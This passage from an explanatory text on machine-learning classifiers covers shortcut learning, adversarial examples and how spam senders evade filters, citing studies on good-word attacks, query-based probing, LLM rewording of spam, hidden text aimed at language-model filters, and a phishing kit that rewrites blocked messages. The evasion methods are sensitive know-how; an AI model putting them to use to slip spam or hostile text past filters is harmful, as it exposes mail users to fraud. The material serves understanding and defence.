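If the filter could use only one feature, training would select red text. A naive Bayes filter that uses both features makes the same decisions as one that uses red text alone, so the presence of known copies never changes the outcome, even though it is the better measure of what spam is. When a message has red text but no known copies, the odds of spam are 24 × 1/9, or about 2.7 to 1, and the filter flags it. When a message has known copies but no red text, the odds are 9 × 1/24, or about 0.4 to 1, and the filter delivers it.

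Now suppose design fashions change and half of all spam and half of all legitimate mail use red text. The filter will be wrong half the time, while a filter that looked only for copies would still be wrong 10% of the time. Testing on held-out old mail would not have revealed this weakness, because red text predicts spam as well there as in the training mail.

Red text is a shortcut in this example, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that shortcuts cause many failures of neural networks that seem unrelated. They demonstrated this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A person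 would go by shape, but position worked equally well, and so did counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned position.

Shape and position were equally good predictors in those pictures, so the network's design determined which one it learned to use. A convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because it applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image.

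Shortcuts also occur in large collections of real images. Most photographs of cows show grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. They also describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Animals also learn shortcuts, as in a maze experiment where rats seemed to tell colours apart but were smelling the paint.

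### Texture and shape

The best-known evidence about what image classifiers learn comes from pictures in which shape and texture disagree. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a program to repaint one image with the surface patterns of another, producing, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 such images from 16 object categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose a category, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, classified the same images.

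In tests with pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, when people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network. Texture alone is often enough to classify ImageNet pictures. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. A network of the same design reached only 10% on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, where texture no longer predicted the category. When ResNet-50 was trained on the repainted pictures, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. The network was therefore able to use shape, but its original training had done little to encourage it.

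Later work has weakened the claim that these networks prefer texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual score is a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could answer with any of their categories, they named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither. People often disagreed about the textures too. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) removed shape, texture or colour from images instead of setting them against each other. It concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape (small pieces of contour), and that modern designs and training methods reduce this reliance considerably.

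Either way, the older networks used an object's overall shape much less than people do. Whether newer models have closed the gap depends on the model. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still favour texture in a conflict test, but that guiding their training with language shifts them towards shape. That test is open to the same objections as the original one. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) gave conflict images to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. These models favoured shape by default, and prompting them about texture only partly changed their answers.

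Vision-language models also learn shortcuts. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test in which models count the legs of 91 well-known animals, each pictured with one extra leg. Dogs have four legs in nearly all of a model's training data, so a model can usually answer "four" correctly without using the picture. According to *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025), the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell severely on such altered images. In some smaller models, a prompt that directed attention to a particular part of the picture could remove the error.

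*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) covers a wider range of misleading associations, 124 types in all. It collects questions about real images that GPT-4o answered wrongly, keeping those where tests with synthetic images traced the error to such an association. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. This score is low partly because every type began as a failure of a leading model, and it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Further training on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, so the models' reliance on these shortcuts was not fixed.

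Text models can use grammar as a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate particular sentence structures with particular subjects and rely on the association to score well. The paper did not test reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. It calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because those models' training data could not be confirmed.

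### Equal scores, different classifiers

Sometimes a classifier can get the best test score only by using a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they already thought were cancerous, so the marks helped predict the label, and a program that ignored them would have scored lower. But patients whom no doctor has examined yet have no such marks, so the shortcut can't help diagnose them.

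D'Amour and colleagues focused on cases where a sound rule and a shortcut score equally well, as with the stars and moons. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that score about the same on the test but behave differently on other data. Which one it produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that set the initial weights.

To find out how common this is, they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random numbers. The 50 networks were almost equally accurate on the standard test, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They then tested the networks on the same pictures with artificial damage. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the standard test did little to predict its accuracy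 on the damaged pictures.

The networks' answers also differed more on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show familiar household objects in unusual positions and settings. On average, a pair of the 50 networks gave different answers to 51% of its pictures, compared with 24% of the standard test pictures from the same categories. A larger model trained on far more data was more accurate and more consistent on the whole, but its scores still varied much more on some damaged pictures than on the standard test.

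The same thing happened with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers trained ten versions and tested them on pictures from a type of camera not used in training. Accuracy varied more between versions on those pictures than on the standard test, and the smaller sample did not fully explain the difference. The researchers also compared two versions' predicted probabilities of disease with how often patients had it. The results for the two versions were nearly identical on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different on the fifth.

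These were laboratory tests and did not measure harm to patients, and ten versions is a small number. Still, the results undermine the common practice of choosing between classifiers by their accuracy on a held-out test. If 50 networks are equally accurate on that test, their scores give no basis for choosing which one to use on pictures unlike those in it.

### Testing a classifier with chosen sentences

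A more informative test uses inputs on which a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is such a test for programs that detect hate speech, which it defines as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members because they belong to it. The team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people who worked on online hate at campaign groups and charities, then wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short cases. Each non-hateful case is a hateful one with a small change, such as "I love immigrants" instead of "I hate immigrants". Five people checked every case, and the team discarded any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

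They tested two commercial products and two versions of Google's language model BERT, each trained on a different set of labelled tweets. One of the products, SiftNinja, labelled nearly everything harmless and caught only 9% of the hateful cases. The table shows the other three classifiers' accuracy on some of the tests.

| Type of sentence | Correct label | BERT, first set | BERT, second set | Google's Perspective |
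|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing without hate | Not hateful | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Hate that uses a slur | Hateful | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | Not hateful | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% |
| Praise for a protected group | Not hateful | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | Not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |

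The classifiers would make these errors if they had learned that slurs and the names of certain groups are signs of hate. Those words may well have been signs of hate in the training tweets, just as "Madam" was a sign of spam in Graham's mail. The classifiers coped with swearing, so they were not merely reacting to rude words. The two BERT models shared a design but made different errors, which suggests that the training data was a cause. Both models had scored only about 70 out of 100 on held-out tweets, by a measure that gives the rare hateful tweets as much weight as the rest. HateCheck showed why these scores were mediocre.

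Language models that classify text from written instructions, without special training for the task, have since improved on these results, but unevenly. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that Llama 3, released by Meta in 2024, misclassified only 15% of the sentences that praised a group but 94% of those that quoted hate to condemn it. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, reran the tests in September 2026 on four models from Chinese companies. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and non-hateful cases) above 95%. One still misclassified 27 of the 173 sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, a far lower error rate than that of any classifier in the table. Some of the improvement may come from training on HateCheck's sentences, which have been public for years.

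Models still miss hate against women more often than hate against other groups, though the gap has narrowed. The first BERT model correctly classified about 35% of sentences about women and about 70% of otherwise identical sentences about other groups. Wang and Song compared results on the 325 hateful sentence patterns that HateCheck includes for all seven groups, so only the name of the group varied. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group.

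Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer. But the difference in the verdicts is real, and a missing definition does not explain it. When the researchers added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the instructions, the gap for women narrowed only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The definition does not list immigration status, and with it in the instructions, Hy4 missed more of the hate against immigrants.

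Some departures from the benchmark's labels are not faults. All four models misclassified the same 26 cases, when about 3 would be expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of these, the text abused an individual or a group that HateCheck does not count as protected, as in "You are human garbage". The models classified text by a broader definition of hate speech than the test's, much as the SpamOrHam voters had a broader idea of spam than the TREC organisers.

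### Changes too small to see

Classifiers can also make mistakes on inputs that look normal. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier misjudges it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why such inputs exist even for very simple classifiers.

Consider a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone may change every pixel by at most *e*. To raise the score as much as possible, they add *e* wherever the weight is positive and subtract *e* wherever it is negative. Pixel *i* then contributes an extra *e* × |wᵢ|, and the total change is

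*e* × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = *e* × *m* × *n*

where *m* is the average absolute weight. To lower the score by the same amount, they reverse every sign. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the picture is, but the change in the score grows with the number of pixels.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, the average absolute weight is 0.05, and *e* is 0.004, about one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Nobody could see the change, yet it moves the score by 0.004 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 2. If the classifier uses logistic regression, a score of 1.5 (a probability of 82%) would drop to −0.5 (38%). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, random changes typically move the score by only about 0.02, a hundredth as much. A classifier can therefore be very stable under random noise and still be easy to mislead on purpose.

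Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were visible at *e* = 0.25, but people could still read the digits easily. For neural networks, whose scores are not simple weighted sums, they calculated how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel and moved every pixel by *e* in the direction that raised it. With *e* at 0.007, they changed how a leading image network classified a photograph without visibly changing the photograph. The same altered image often misleads several networks with different designs, so an attacker may not need access to the network they want to fool.

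A spam filter that adds up evidence from words has the same weakness. Senders exploit it by adding innocent words, even though the recipient can see them.

### Real patterns or accidents

The arithmetic is exact for weighted sums, but researchers dispute how far it explains adversarial examples in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to high dimension combined with nearly linear architectures, which designers choose because they are easier to train. Some less linear designs proved more resistant. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is roughly linear between an image and its altered version. It found that the network's output changed slope more often along the adversarial direction than along random ones. This counts against the linear account as a description of deep networks, even though attacks derived from it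 work well.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain faint patterns that really predict the category but can be reversed by tiny changes. People do not notice these patterns, but a classifier trained to lower its average loss uses them because they help it predict the category.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers altered pictures until a network misread them, for instance mistaking a dog for a cat. They gave each picture the wrong label that the alteration was meant to produce, then trained a new network on these pictures. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network did far better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It must have learned something true about cats from pictures that looked like dogs, and the alterations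 were the only plausible source.

This result suggests that adversarial examples are not merely accidents of a limited training set, because an accidental pattern would not help with new pictures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis of the dispute, draws the same conclusion. Limited data could still play a part, because a network may need more pictures to learn which predictive patterns survive small changes than to learn which patterns predict the category.

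Preetum Nakkiran's reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), showed that the explanation does not cover every case. He constructed altered images that misled one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with each other.

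There is good evidence that some adversarial examples use real patterns, but probably not all of them do. If Ilyas and colleagues are even partly right, a network that uses fragile patterns is doing what its training rewarded, and testing it on more data of the same kind would only confirm its high score. Making the network ignore these patterns requires changing its training, for example by including altered images.

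### Whether altered images also sway people

If the patterns are really in the images, people might be slightly sensitive to them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, selected alterations that misled many different networks and briefly showed people the altered images. The alterations influenced which category people chose. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtler changes also influenced people. When asked which of two altered versions of a picture looked more like a cat, for example, people chose the one altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance.

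Other experiments asked people to guess what a machine would call an altered image, which is a different task from saying what they see. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people guessed reliably better than chance, even for images that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputes the importance of this result. It reports that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely, and that people seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the experimenters controlled the choice of images and the answers people could choose from, agreement fell almost to chance.

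The experiments with brief or subtle alterations are therefore the better evidence. They make it unlikely that networks respond only to patterns that have no effect on human vision, but they do not show that people are equally vulnerable. People's answers shifted only slightly, when they were hurried or had to choose between two similar pictures. This effect is much weaker than the one on networks, which can confidently label an elephant as a clock when a person with time to look still sees an elephant.

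## How senders adapt to get past a filter

Spam changes in response to filters, whereas elephants and house numbers stay the same when a network learns to recognise them. Senders earn less when a filter blocks their messages, so they observe or guess which ones it stopped and write the next ones differently. This is adversarial adaptation, a deliberate change of behaviour by people who want the classifier to be wrong. It is mostly evasion, in which a sender changes a message so that a trained filter misjudges it, though some senders also try to corrupt the mail a filter learns from.

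A fixed test set, such as TREC's recorded mail, does not capture how senders react to a filter. Learning methods that allow for gradual change in the data do not fully solve the problem either, because spam changes in response to the classifier itself. Once a filter relies on a word, senders have a reason to stop using it.

### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between Classifier, the filter's designer, and Adversary, the sender. Adversary can alter spam before sending it but cannot alter anyone else's legitimate mail.

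Each player has gains and costs. Adversary gains when spam reaches an inbox and pays for every change to a message:

Adversary's gain = average over all messages of [U(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Here x is the original message, A(x) is the version Adversary sends, C(A(x)) is the category the filter assigns to that version, and y is the true category. U is the value of the filter's classification to Adversary, and W is the cost of turning x into A(x). Classifier's gain has the same form, but it uses Classifier's own values for right and wrong classifications and replaces W with the cost of measuring features. That cost is close to zero for email, but in counter-terrorism, which the model also covers, measuring a feature may take a team of investigators.

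Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if every change either costs the same fixed amount or is impossible. But finding an equilibrium generally takes far too much computation, and its strategies are meant only for play against a perfect opponent, so they studied a sequence of moves instead. Classifier first trains a naive Bayes filter on ordinary mail, as if nobody would react. Adversary then finds the lowest-cost set of changes that would bring each blocked message below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth. Finally, Classifier replaces the filter with one that accounts for those changes.

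The new filter differs from the old one in a single probability. A naive Bayes filter estimates how often a message like x′ occurs in spam. The new one estimates how often Adversary would send x′, by adding up the probabilities of all the original messages that would end up as x′:

P(x′ is sent | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x with A(x) = x′

Suppose that a blatant advertisement makes up 10% of spam, and that the same text with the word "syntax" added makes up 0.1% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. The old filter delivers the second version because it is ten times as common in legitimate mail. If spammers add "syntax" to every copy of the advertisement, the second version will make up 10.1% of spam. The new filter accounts for this change and blocks the second version.

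Dalvi and colleagues tried this on Ling-Spam, the collection of linguists' mail and 481 spams that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used. Adversary gained 20 units for each delivered spam and lost 1 for each word it added or replaced, so it could make up to 20 changes without a net loss. The table shows how many of the 481 spams each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as delivering a spam.

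| What Adversary could do | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the filter that expects changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

With 20 added words, every spam got past the ordinary filter. The second filter did about as well as if no spam had been altered, except against synonyms. It also blocked no legitimate mail in the two word-adding tests, while the ordinary filter blocked two messages. This small improvement came about because the second filter is built on the assumption that Adversary never sends undisguised spam when disguising it takes little effort. It therefore treats a message that looks like undisguised spam as legitimate, and would deliver the original advertisement in the example above. Undisguised spam from a sender unaware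 of the filter would also get through, but the experiment included no such senders.

The model also assumes that each player knows what the other stands to gain and lose, that Adversary knows every weight in the first filter, and that Classifier knows how Adversary will respond. Adversary does not expect Classifier to respond. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that real players would have to guess at much of this. The 481 missed spams therefore reflect a perfectly informed sender facing an unsuspecting filter, and the 93 reflect a filter whose designer could predict the sender's every move.

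### Thirteen ordinary words

The arithmetic of naive Bayes explains why a few words are enough. The message with the words "prize", "claim", "transfer" and "meeting" had spam odds of 100 to 1. Suppose its sender adds 13 words that are each a little more common in legitimate mail than in spam, with a likelihood ratio of 0.7. The new odds are

100 × 0.7¹³ ≈ 0.97

or slightly less than even, and the probability of spam falls from 99% to 49%. A filter with a threshold of 0.9, which needs odds of more than 9 to 1, would stop flagging the message after only seven added words, because 100 × 0.7⁷ is about 8.2.

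Each stray word a sender adds is weak evidence on its own, but as with the altered images, many small changes in the same direction add up to a large one. A reader still sees an offer of a prize in return for a transfer, and the added words do not make it any more honest. The filter only multiplies ratios for individual words, with no representation of the offer, so an irrelevant word can cancel a relevant one.

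### What senders can learn without knowing the weights

A real sender does not know a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the sender knows the filter perfectly and asked how much a sender could learn from the filter's decisions alone. Their sender starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and can submit more messages to see whether each gets through. They measured success by how close the sender comes to the smallest change that gets the blocked message delivered, using a number of test messages that does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

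Some filters, such as naive Bayes and logistic regression filters, can work by adding up weights for words that are either present or absent. Against such a filter, the sender can provably always find a disguise that needs less than twice the minimum number of changes. This is because any disguise meets that limit if it contains no unnecessary change and no single new change could replace two existing ones. Where features vary continuously, the sender can get as close to the minimum cost as desired, because it is enough to change the one feature with the most effect for its cost.

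Keeping the weights secret therefore does little to protect such filters if senders can see the verdicts. Lowd and Meek confirmed this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The number of queries stayed reasonable, and a sender with a list of 1,000 words to try did almost as well as one with 23,000. The proof does not extend to neural networks, where the effect of one word depends on the others.

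A spammer usually wants to disguise millions of messages, so a list of words that would help any spam get through is more useful than one tailored to a single message. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek estimated how many such words a spammer would have to add to each message to get half of all currently blocked spam delivered. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on messages labeled by Hotmail volunteers, then tested them on 10,000 messages from the first eight days of May 2004.

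| Where the sender's words come from | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest words in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words far commoner in ordinary English than in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| Test messages, quick search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Test messages, thorough search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without feedback, 150 words or fewer were enough against either filter, and with feedback, about 30. Guessing was less reliable than the second row suggests, because the best list for one filter was the worst for the other. Words from news reports worked best against naive Bayes, but 735 of them were needed against the logistic regression filter. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them.

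Logistic regression was more accurate than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, missing 31% fewer spams at the same false positive rate, but it was also more vulnerable. A well-informed sender needed only nine words to get past it. Training had given some words very large weights, which improved the filter's accuracy on ordinary mail but also let senders get past it with few words. When Lowd and Meek forced the weights to be smaller, senders needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to get past than naive Bayes.

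All these figures apply to filters that flagged 10% of the mail labelled legitimate, a rate inflated by the volunteers' labelling errors. In a brief trial at 5%, both filters were easier to get past. Flagging less legitimate mail requires a higher threshold, so a sender doesn't have to lower a spam message's score as much to get it through.

### How a good sign becomes a bad one

A word that disguises spam soon stops working if the filter keeps learning. Suppose one of the 13 added words occurs in 100 of every 1,000 legitimate messages and 70 of every 1,000 spams, a spam-to-legitimate ratio of 0.7. If senders add it to another 50 of those 1,000 spams, the ratio rises to 1.2. Once all 13 words have changed this way and the filter has learned the new ratios, the padding multiplies the odds of spam by about 11 instead of dividing them by about 100. The message that had slipped through at even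 odds would now have odds of more than 1,000 to 1 of being spam.

Habeas, a US company, owned the copyright to a haiku that was meant to mark legitimate email. It licensed the haiku only to senders who accepted its rules of conduct for email and could sue spammers who copied it, but spammers copied it anyway. Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, reports that in early December 2003 the haiku went from indicating legitimate mail to indicating spam in less than a week.

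He observed this on a single stream of test mail, so the speed may have differed elsewhere. But the case shows that no feature of the text can permanently identify honest senders, because spammers can include anything legitimate senders can. Companies that had followed the rules suffered too, since a filter that had learned the new pattern would count the haiku against them.

Dalvi and colleagues found a similar reversal in their model when they let the game continue. Each time Adversary added the words that looked most legitimate, Classifier learned to give them less weight as evidence of legitimate email. Adversary then switched to other words, and the first set became rare in spam again and therefore useful to Adversary again. Neither side settled on a strategy, and Classifier's performance alternated between two levels.

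Retraining also worked in Lowd and Meek's experiments. Their word lists cut the amount of spam that the original filters blocked by 63% to nearly 100%. After training on some of the altered messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the senders in this test kept using the same lists, so it did not measure how well the retrained filters would block spam from a sender who searched for new words.

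### Neural filters and mail written by language models

The filters in these early studies gave each word a fixed weight. Neural networks can also use context and word order, so they might be harder to mislead. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) tested six such filters on several collections, including one that combined Enron's legitimate mail with a similar amount of spam.

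To choose which words to change, they measured how strongly one of the filters associated each word with spam. This filter was an LSTM, a network that reads a text in order and carries information forward from earlier words. They used the same scores against all six filters, changing about 3% of the text. In one test, they replaced the chosen words with a symbol for unknown words, much as a bad misspelling would make a word unrecognisable, and in another they used synonyms. They also had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, write 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages from scratch. The table shows the filters' accuracy in per cent.

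| Filter | Unaltered mail | Words made unrecognisable | Synonyms | Mail written by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 55.4 | 96.3 | 45.6 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 76.3 | 97.4 | 39.8 |
| Fully connected network | 98.4 | 81.1 | 96.8 | 32.2 |
| Convolutional network | 98.9 | 88.8 | 97.1 | 39.5 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 85.6 | 96.6 | 39.6 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 55.4 | 93.8 | 71.0 |

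Since about half the messages were spam, a filter that gave every message the same label would score about 50%. Two of the six filters fell almost to that level. The LSTM's drop is unsurprising because its own scores had guided the choice of words, but DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT already trained on a large body of general text, fell just as far. A sender who can study one filter may therefore be able to sharply reduce the accuracy of another.

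When Hotoğlu and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, filter accuracy fell little, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonyms, so the messages hardly changed. But synonyms got most of the spam through in an experiment by Dalvi and colleagues, where the sender could search for the most useful ones. Hotoğlu and colleagues also altered words in legitimate messages, which spammers cannot do, so their accuracy figures do not show what a spammer alone could achieve. The figures also do not measure whether an altered spam message would still persuade anyone.

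The GPT-3.5 text in the last column was produced without information about the filters or any attempt to evade them, yet five of the six filters did worse than random guessing on it. They had been trained on mail from the early 2000s, and this polished text resembled neither their spam nor their legitimate examples. DistilBERT did best here, although it had been among the worst at handling unrecognisable words, so resistance to one kind of change did not predict resistance to another.

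Spammers can use a language model to reword existing spam. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (2024), Josten and Weis had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword spam and then ran SpamAssassin on the results. SpamAssassin classified up to 73.7% of the reworded messages as legitimate, compared with at most 0.4% when words were replaced using a dictionary. The rewording cost about 0.17 cents per message. A language model can remove the vocabulary of spam while keeping the offer, whereas adding words to a message leaves that vocabulary in place. Rewording does not change the reputation of the server that sends the message or of the site it links to.

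### Hidden text and automatic rewriting in 2026

Most of the recent evidence about what senders do in practice comes from companies that sell email security. These companies see a great deal of hostile mail, but they also profit when people are alarmed by it, and they rarely publish enough for outsiders to check their figures.

In July, Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reported more than a million phishing messages since April that promised gift cards, points or other rewards from retailers. The senders had added harmless text that the recipient's mail program did not display, a trick known as text salting that dates from the early 2000s. According to Xakep's *Спам-фильтры на основе ИИ можно обмануть с помощью старого трюка* (2026), a Russian account of Barracuda's findings, conventional filters mostly handle it well because they remove hidden elements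 and treat large amounts of invisible text as suspicious. Some filters based on language models do worse because they receive the visible text and the underlying code as one sequence and cannot always distinguish the parts the recipient will see.

If this account is right, newer filters have a weakness that older ones had overcome. The filter in effect processes a different message from the one the person reads, as with the two v's in "vvesternunion.biz". Hiding the padding also helps the sender because the reader never sees the stray words.

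Barracuda's count of a million messages, however, covers only attempts it caught and does not show how many got past any filter. Sublime Security, another vendor, found phishing messages that concealed an Adidas newsletter or an entire romance novel. Its engineer Luke Wescott said in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine circumstances in which it would. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports a rise in hidden text between March 2024 and July 2025, so senders evidently consider it worth the effort. Its success rate against current filters is unknown.

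Other tools automate the search for wording that gets through. TechRadar's *While attackers use AI to create better phishing lures* describes TheMailer, a phishing kit that Varonis, also a security company, found on a criminal forum. Its sellers have advertised it there since March 2026, at $3,000 to $6,000 for a lifetime licence. The kit checks whether test messages reach the inbox and has a commercial language model rewrite those that land in the spam folder before it tries again. It uses the query model of Lowd and Meek, with a language model proposing the changes.

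Varonis gives no success rate, and sellers of criminal software have an incentive to exaggerate. Varonis also analyzed a second kit and found that its AI assistant's drafts still needed editing, according to Techzine's *Bluekit combines AI and phishing in a new all-in-one platform*. These reports are good evidence that criminals can buy automatic rewriting, but weak evidence of how much it increases the spam people receive.

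### A superhuman Go program with a weakness

Even a more accurate filter may be vulnerable to senders who adapt to it. The board game Go offers a test of this idea, because programs now play it far better than any person and researchers can measure their strength precisely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

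The program won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go well. Its most successful strategy drew KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. A competent human player would notice the danger, but KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. People could also learn the strategy. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, had used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

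KataGo was strong on average but had a real weakness. It trained by playing against itself, and the positions that exposed the weakness rarely came up in those games. An opponent who looked for them could reach them in almost every game. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is a similar average, taken over messages that nobody chose with that filter in mind.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, training it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and building a Go program with a different network design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

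Go should be easier for machine learning than spam filtering, since its rules never change and nobody disputes who has won. But the attackers could play as many games as they liked against a program that did not learn from its losses, whereas a mail provider can limit how many messages a stranger sends and update its filter in the meantime. The Go results therefore give strong reason to doubt that higher average accuracy alone will stop determined senders, but they do not measure how often those senders will succeed.

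### What favours the sender

A sender needs only one version of a message to get past a filter. If the filter blocks 99% of the sender's variations, and each attempt is independent of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* variations gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. The sender can then send that version to many people before the filter learns to block it. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that blocks one variation will often block others for the same reason. These figures are therefore too high for a sender who changes only the wording, but a 99% block rate still gives much less protection against repeated attempts than it seems to.

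Senders also get better feedback than the filter's operator. They can find out almost at once whether a test message got through, but the operator learns of a missed spam only if someone reports it. Graham-Cumming used a second filter to learn which added words got past the first, and Yerazunis later passed on his advice that a filter should never reveal its decisions to senders. Following this advice removes one source of feedback, but a sender can still open an account with a public mail service and look in its spam folder. Lowd and Meek considered having the filter give occasional wrong answers, but a sender could average out the errors by sending more test messages, while ordinary users would have to tolerate them.

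A sender loses almost nothing when a filter blocks a spam message, but an operator who lowers the filter's threshold to catch a new disguise will also block more legitimate mail.

### What limits the sender

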